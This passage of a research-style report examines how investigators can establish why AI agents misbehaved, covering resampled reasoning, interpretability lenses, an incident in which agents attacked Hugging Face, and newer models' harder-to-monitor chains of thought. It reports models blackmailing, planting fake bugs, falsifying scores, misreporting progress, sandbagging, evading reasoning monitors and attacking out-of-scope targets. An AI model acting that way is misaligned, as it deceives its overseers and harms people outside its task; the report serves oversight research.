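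Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements work more like rationalisations than causes. They are probably right about the statements, but the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the threat could still have influenced the model without being mentioned. In the original Anthropic study, as quoted by a reader replying to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, most models still blackmailed when the threat of replacement was the only remaining conflict. The two studies used partly different models, but their findings are compatible, because a model can react to a threat without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive.

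Testing a sentence's influence by writing one and inserting it into the reasoning can underestimate its effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. All had effects close to zero. The researchers then had the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation in which it raised the doubt or concern itself. These sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped blackmail completely.

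The reason seems to be that an inserted sentence often doesn't fit. In one example the model was considering the executive's passcode when the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." It went straight on to discuss his keycard. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few words about 25% of the time in the blackmail scenario, compared with 11% for the model's own. An investigator who relied on handwritten insertions might therefore conclude that scruples never affect the model, when in fact it had only ignored a clumsy interruption. (Some of the difference may come from content, since a sentence the model writes for the occasion can be more specific.)

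Resampling would suit several passages from the Hugging Face case, such as "peers doing it", which one agent wrote before continuing the attack. An investigator with access to the model could cut the text off just before those words, collect a hundred continuations that never mention what other agents are doing, and count how often the next command still continues the attack. Stopping at the next command avoids having to recreate the agent's computer and the message board as they were at that moment, which is the hardest practical problem.

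The method can also help when the model never mentions the influence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for the name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such decisions. But across 500 chains of thought for each version, the model tended to write somewhat different things about a Black woman and a White man, for example about whether the candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences accounted statistically for 77.5% of the gap in its decisions. Reading a single chain of thought would not have revealed this pattern, and searching for a false statement of the reason would have found nothing.

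### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model why it did what it did. Its answer may be invented, because a model asked to explain an action will produce plausible reasons, much as it can write a good essay on either side of a question.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how readily this happens. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then asked again, but wrote the start of its answer themselves so that it chose the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. When the inserted text was a plain factual error, the model usually corrected itself or stopped. Investigators usually ask about motives, which are closer to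 preferences than to facts, so a model may make them up.

If an investigator asks a model about its earlier reasoning while the full transcript is still in its context, the model can draw on the internal results it computes as it processes that reasoning. A fresh copy of the model that is given only a summary of what happened has no more access to the original reasons than any other reader would.

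An answer can also be dishonest. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5 into 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead, then asked it for a brief progress report. On a scale from 0 for an outright admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its reports scored 0.25 on average. After the researchers trained it to reflect on its principles when interrupted, the score improved to 0.07. Training can therefore change how a model accounts for its conduct, so an investigator can't assume that a model that gives a thoughtful answer also behaved thoughtfully.

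Questioning the model is still worthwhile if its answers lead to something the investigator can check. If the model says it avoided a server because of a warning in a file, the investigator can look for the file, remove the warning and rerun the model. Asking the model to explain actions it never took also helps. If it explains those just as fluently, its other explanations deserve little weight.

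### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. Anyone with access to the model can recompute them from a transcript, but working out what they mean is difficult.

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, use a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect what the model writes, both immediately and later on, and average this over a thousand varied texts. For layer ℓ, this gives a table of numbers

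J_ℓ = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at layer ℓ)

Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ, and converting the result into words the way the model's last step normally does, produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say at some point. Averaging over many texts is essential because it picks out concepts the model is generally ready to put into words, even if it doesn't do so on this occasion. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the thoughts a person can describe, rather than the processing that keeps them upright.

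The researchers applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant a fake one. The lens ranked "fake" highly as the model wrote "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as it typed the false figures. In a third, the model quietly replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value, and the lens showed "hiding" and "secret".

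In these cases, the actions already showed that something was misleading. The lens adds some evidence that the model itself treated its action as misleading, which is what an investigator needs when an agent describes a suspicious change in bland terms. But the words don't show who is hiding what from whom. Gurnee and colleagues note that "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong output, and they attribute it to the system prompt, which had described the tool calls as private.

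Developers' system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's tests, now include analyses of this type. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes tests that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated, and it estimates how often the model was aware of being evaluated without saying so. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes large-scale monitoring of activations during training. Published notes on that card, *Section 4b*, describe a system that looked for internal patterns associated with concepts such as deception and flagged transcripts in which they were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. A threshold like this will flag some transcripts however well the model behaves, so a flag is a reason to read the transcript but does not by itself show misbehaviour.

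The cases from the Mythos Preview card are less clear-cut than some accounts suggest. The blogger akulakov writes in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that patterns for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active in several episodes while the chain of thought was "clean". In one episode, an earlier version of the model accidentally found a restricted answer and submitted it with a deliberately widened margin of error. But akulakov also quotes the model's reasoning that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so the chain of thought was not really clean. In another episode, described in *White-Box Interpretability*, a pattern for guilt was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The pattern responded to words like "dishonest", so an attentive reader of the text might have noticed the problem too.

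The evidence so far is correlational. To test whether a concept influences behaviour, researchers can remove it from the activations and run the model again. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario like the one above. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, but it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed about thirty words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

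The model's suspicion that it was being tested had therefore prevented some blackmail. The model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so the suspicion wasn't the only thing preventing it. A repeat of this experiment should also include runs with the same number of unrelated words removed, to check whether the disruption alone makes the model behave worse.

Unlike resampling, this can test for an influence the model never wrote down. Researchers could remove "survival" and "shutdown" in the same way to see whether that changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

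The lens has serious limitations, which its developers acknowledge. It produces only single tokens, so an idea like "prompt injection" appears in pieces. Some of its lists make no sense. Most importantly, a model can do a lot of routine processing without the concepts the lens picks out, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not involve those concepts either. They can't predict which tasks will involve them. The absence of "deceive" from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't deceiving anyone. Other tools translate activations into whole sentences, which are easier to read but more likely to contain made-up content.

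### What the Hugging Face investigators could test

The METR and Redwood team could do none of this with the internal model. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could no longer use it. Removing access was a sensible precaution, but the team's claims about what caused the agents' behaviour therefore rest on observation.

Observation can be enough to test an interpretation if the agents' circumstances happened to differ in a way that helps separate the possible explanations. For example, tasks that no model has ever solved were far more common among those the agents discussed than in ExploitGym as a whole, which supports the claim that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. The agents did not choose their tasks, so this pattern is unlikely to come from the worst-behaved agents picking impossible ones. There is no similar support for the claim that agents joined the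 attack partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Nearly all of the agents had something to gain from the attack, so there is no comparison group of agents that could only help others.

The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, and they had 122 of its transcripts from the board. In principle they could have resampled from those, but they didn't have time, and the results might not have applied to the internal model.

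METR published a proposal on what it thought such an investigation needs on 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed the terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wanted investigators to ask how agents' reasoning changed during an incident, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

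| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
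| AI classifiers run over the training data, for example to count similar incidents | Nothing, as the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Nothing |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

The investigation was much stronger on reading transcripts than on running experiments. METR had allowed for this by suggesting that narrower investigations could quickly establish the basic facts. But reading more transcripts, however good the access, can't answer the questions about worse behaviour and remedies, because they concern situations that haven't occurred.

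### An experiment on helping

The transcripts fit several explanations of why the agents helped one another, so an experiment would be useful. Researchers could start by testing how much of the help depended on the hope of a better score.

They would put one agent in a sealed environment with a task and a simulated message board. One message is a request to run a test that will use up a fifth of the agent's remaining budget. The result will show how a certain scorer works, which would help twenty other agents. In one condition, that scorer also marks the agent's own task. In the other, a different program marks it, so the result can't improve the agent's score. Both conditions use the same share of the budget, offer the same benefit to others and are otherwise worded identically. The only term that changes in the earlier formula for self-risking experiments is g, the improvement in the agent's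 own chance of passing.

The researchers should record whether the agent runs the test, whatever it writes about its reasons. They can use the chain of thought to check that the agent understood the situation. If it never notices that a different program will mark its work, its decision is weak evidence of its motives. The researchers should also record how often agents suspect that they are being tested, as Gemini did with the shutdown notice.

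Suppose the researchers expect 60% of agents to help when they can benefit and 30% when they can't. The number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3 and p̄ is their average, 0.45. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which has a one in twenty chance of finding a difference when there is none. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives about 42 runs per condition. Smaller differences require many more runs, and telling 60% from 50% would take about 388 per condition.

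Each agent needs its own board, so that the 42 runs are independent. The runs should also be spread over several scenarios and wordings, with each used equally often in both conditions. Otherwise the result might depend on a single phrase, as it partly did in the shutdown tests.

If the rates were 60% and 30%, about half of the help would depend on the chance of a better score. The other half could still come from concern for peers, obedience or habit. It would help to add a third condition in which the request stays the same but the agent knows that the result will be useless to everyone. If the agent still helps in 30% of runs, it is probably obeying or acting out of habit. If it hardly ever helps, the benefit to others must have mattered. Forty-two runs would again be enough to tell 30% from 5%. The experiment would not distinguish concern for peers from "a general aversion to causing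 perceived harm to other agents", which the University of California researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) suggest as an explanation for models protecting one another.

The experiment would take only 126 runs. But to learn about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have to unlock the internal model and run it in an environment it could be sure was sealed.

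## Is the reasoning of newer models becoming harder to use as evidence?

The reasoning of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to use as evidence than that of earlier models, though the difference is much smaller on long, difficult tasks than on short ones. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, eight days after the reports on the Hugging Face incident. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, and that Google finds Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors.

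### Training pressure on the reasoning

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. This is especially bad for investigators, because they still have incidents to investigate but the reasoning no longer explains them.

Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from graders, the AI models that score a model's work during training. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had sometimes failed to do so. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review adds that Anthropic also accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Neither figure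 measures how often the reasoning changed a score.

OpenAI found no damage that it could easily measure. Graders gave similar rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, but describes a kind of damage that these checks would miss. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader lowers its score each time. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 runs in a million. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The model could learn to leave out the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. Companies now do so much of this training that even a tiny share of it might be enough to teach the model this, though the corrected figure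 makes that less likely.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had. The experiments produced little change in the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model might learn to drop a rare, damning remark much faster than it learns to sound confident. The review's author puts the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

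If it did happen, the chance of a mention (v in the earlier formula) would have fallen for one subject only. An investigator could search a thousand transcripts for that motive, find nothing and learn very little, even though the same transcripts would still show the agents' plans well.

Other kinds of training may matter more than these accidents. Companies train new models partly on the output of old ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can pass from one model to the next. Training pressure on the final answers can also affect the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes another cause, rewards that don't match what the developer wanted. A company could have all of these problems even if it never graded the reasoning.

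### Reasoning that is hard to read

When training rewards only results, little keeps the reasoning in ordinary English. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher notes that models already use some words in unusual ways, but that it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring. The Hugging Face investigators had to mark some of their paraphrases as doubtful, even though they had the surrounding text.

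AISI, whose findings OpenAI published with its own, found that Astra compresses its reasoning more than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI's researchers could generally understand the raw text but came across more phrases with no clear meaning, some of which they expect would make sense with more context. AISI tested only single exchanges, but has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets less legible in the later turns of a longer task. In a run that lasts for days, an investigator has plenty of context, but nearly all of the text comes from later turns.

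A change in tone could do more harm than strange vocabulary, because readers may believe a euphemism, whereas an unknown word at least shows them that something is missing. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model gets a programming task that it can complete only by cheating. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as normal code modularization. OpenAI calls this "mildly euphemistic" and doesn't think it is necessarily deliberate. The Hugging Face investigators could say that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope because the agents had written so bluntly. If those agents had called it "extended diagnostics", the evidence that they knew would have been much weaker, even with the same commands.

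Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score of how easily a person can follow the reasoning. An earlier version of their proposal measured the share of the text that counts as human language, which would not have detected either of Astra's problems. Google says Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", so the drift isn't equally bad everywhere, at least by the companies' own accounts.

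### Control over what the model writes

Investigators have trusted written reasoning partly because models seemed bad at manipulating it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from early 2026, describes a test called CoT-Control. It gives a model an ordinary question with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lower-case letters. The thirteen models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noticed that they were failing but didn't correct it. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both made control harder. During the training of one small open model, its score on the test fell more than tenfold.

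When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time. Sol managed 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control over its reasoning also *increased* during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning was not a significant factor. AISI found a similar jump in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

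In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then answered correctly. This shows that Astra's written reasoning can have nothing to do with its answer. The question needs only recall, though, so the example doesn't show that Astra could plan a break-in while writing about something unrelated.

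The earlier models may also have had more control over their reasoning than they appeared to. *The First Few Tokens Matter* examines two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which begin their reasoning with "Okay" about 99% of the time, even when an instruction about the reasoning rules this out. Blocking the usual opening words and letting the models continue freely raised average compliance from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. So these models could control their reasoning much better than the test had suggested, but they rarely began it in a way that followed the instruction.

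However, most of the improvement was in adding things to the reasoning or changing its style. Leaving something out matters much more to an investigator, and it seems to be a separate skill. Across twelve models, those that were good at omission were mostly no better, and often worse, at the other tasks. Omission was the only skill that sometimes accompanied lower monitorability, so an investigator should ask for the omission score separately. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on all eight types of instruction in its test.

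A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide something. OpenAI has two tests of whether Astra does, and their results suggest different answers.

In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that had access only to Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that such a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor, and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

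In the other, OpenAI told models to answer questions about dangerous subjects wrongly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Telling Astra about the monitor made little difference here. When OpenAI told the models to evade detection, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

With a detection rate of 11% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 1%, finding no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning lowers its probability only from 50% to about 47%. The model's actions provide little further evidence, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an accidental one.

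The Hugging Face agents reasoned openly about defrauding the scorer, which suggested that their reasoning was candid. Agents running on Astra might tailor their reasoning to whoever reads it, so an investigator would need separate evidence that it was candid.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it thinks the model behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning. Tests that count actions are more reassuring. In one, agents came across a message board with unauthorised instructions. Sol followed them 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

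### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Astra can also do far more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI gave it competition maths problems and made it answer immediately. Astra solved half of the problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that would take about 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

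This partly explains the drop in monitorability. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter chains of thought, including more that are empty or nearly empty, and says that Astra seems to have less need to write down its reasoning.

Some people suspected a change in the model's design. A *looped* Transformer sends information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next token, so a result from a high layer can return to a lower one without becoming text. The number of layers a token effectively passes through is

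effective depth = fixed layers + (looped layers × number of loops)

Raschka, who thinks the idea is overhyped, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. The loop lets the model do more computation per token without adding parameters.

The Information reported just before Astra's release that the model uses loops. Kahn (2026) discusses the alarm this caused in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer, but this is wrong for Astra, whose system card includes samples of its chain of thought. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed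 the design.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitorability was getting worse, but attributed this to reasons unrelated to the design.

Even doubling the depth might matter a good deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a finding from open-weight models that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of task a model can do without writing anything down. If that held for Astra, doubling the depth would equal about 2.6 such increases and multiply the length by about six. The post's author isn't very confident in the figure and expects loops to help less than extra layers would. An informal test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found that Astra could follow chains of simple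 calculations about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, and four times as long as Sol. That could be because Astra is deeper or just because it is better at arithmetic.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of loops directly. They took a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose loops they could adjust, gave it the answer to a question, presented as a user's guess, and told it not to mention the guess. A monitor checked whether the reasoning revealed that the model had relied on the guess.

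| Type of question | Monitorability with 4 loops | Monitorability with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On five other tasks, the extra loops made little difference. Looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Four loops is this model's default, so the fall may partly come from running it in an unusual way. A model this small is also a poor guide to Astra. Still, the experiment suggests that the amount of unwritten computation matters more than whether it happens in a loop.

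Some research models do much more reasoning outside text than any product is known to. One experimental model, Huginn, can run up to 64 loops per token, and others reason in continuous internal states with no text at all. Davies and Bearman write that no leading model has been confirmed to use such a design, though it could be more efficient and companies may be tempted to adopt it. Greenblatt worries that a company could train a model with a few loops and later increase the number. Commenting on the Hugging Face case, he warned that future agents may reason "entirely or almost entirely" in activations. Agents that could plan how to falsify their records without writing the plan down would leave only the falsified records.

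### Why long tasks still leave written evidence

Astra's chains of thought are more informative when they are longer. In three of OpenAI's tests, including SHADE-Arena's secret side tasks, most of the gap between Astra and Sol disappeared when their chains of thought were equally long. Like earlier models, Astra also had less control over its reasoning as the text grew longer.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it needed to write out. It gave the model a programming task and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem and put the answer in its code. Each problem took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected the hidden maths. Although the monitor was already looking for irrelevant maths, this is good evidence that Astra can't yet disguise long reasoning as something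 else.

Astra's reasoning can also still show whether it recognised the limits of its task. AISI put it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra considered what was in scope every time, then often attacked outside targets anyway. In some runs it asked for permission, received only an automated reply, wrote that the reply was automated, and went ahead. An investigator could conclude from this that Astra had the relevant information, just as with the Hugging Face agents. (Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, so it is less clear whether it thought anyone would be harmed.)

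Longer reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In two of OpenAI's tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. Astra's answers shifted in response to OpenAI's changes to the prompt, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of those changes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in Qwen3-8B on problems the model could not solve without writing out its reasoning.

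A long task also contains many quick decisions, such as choosing a file name or picking one account over another, and these often show whom an agent meant to deceive. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, these decisions will probably disappear from the text first, even while the technical plan remains.

### Can developers reverse the decline?

Training may be able to restore some of what it has damaged. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models with deliberately degraded reasoning and trained them to increase the *mutual information* between what they wrote and what they then produced:

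mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

This method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability and also helped models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But the objective rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and a plan can predict an action perfectly without revealing the motive. An investigator would want to know whether a developer had used this method, and to see tests of whether it also made motives more visible.

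OpenAI is looking for ways to undo Astra's increased control in future models, and is investigating methods that monitor activations instead of text. It says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it has other ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

Outsiders have little means of checking this. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some but not all of the five measures they recommend, and that the results come mostly from private tests. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes also estimating how many steps of reasoning a model can do in sequence without writing anything down. Neither proposal would help much with a particular incident unless investigators could also read what the agent wrote. During AISI's tests of Astra,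 up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs.
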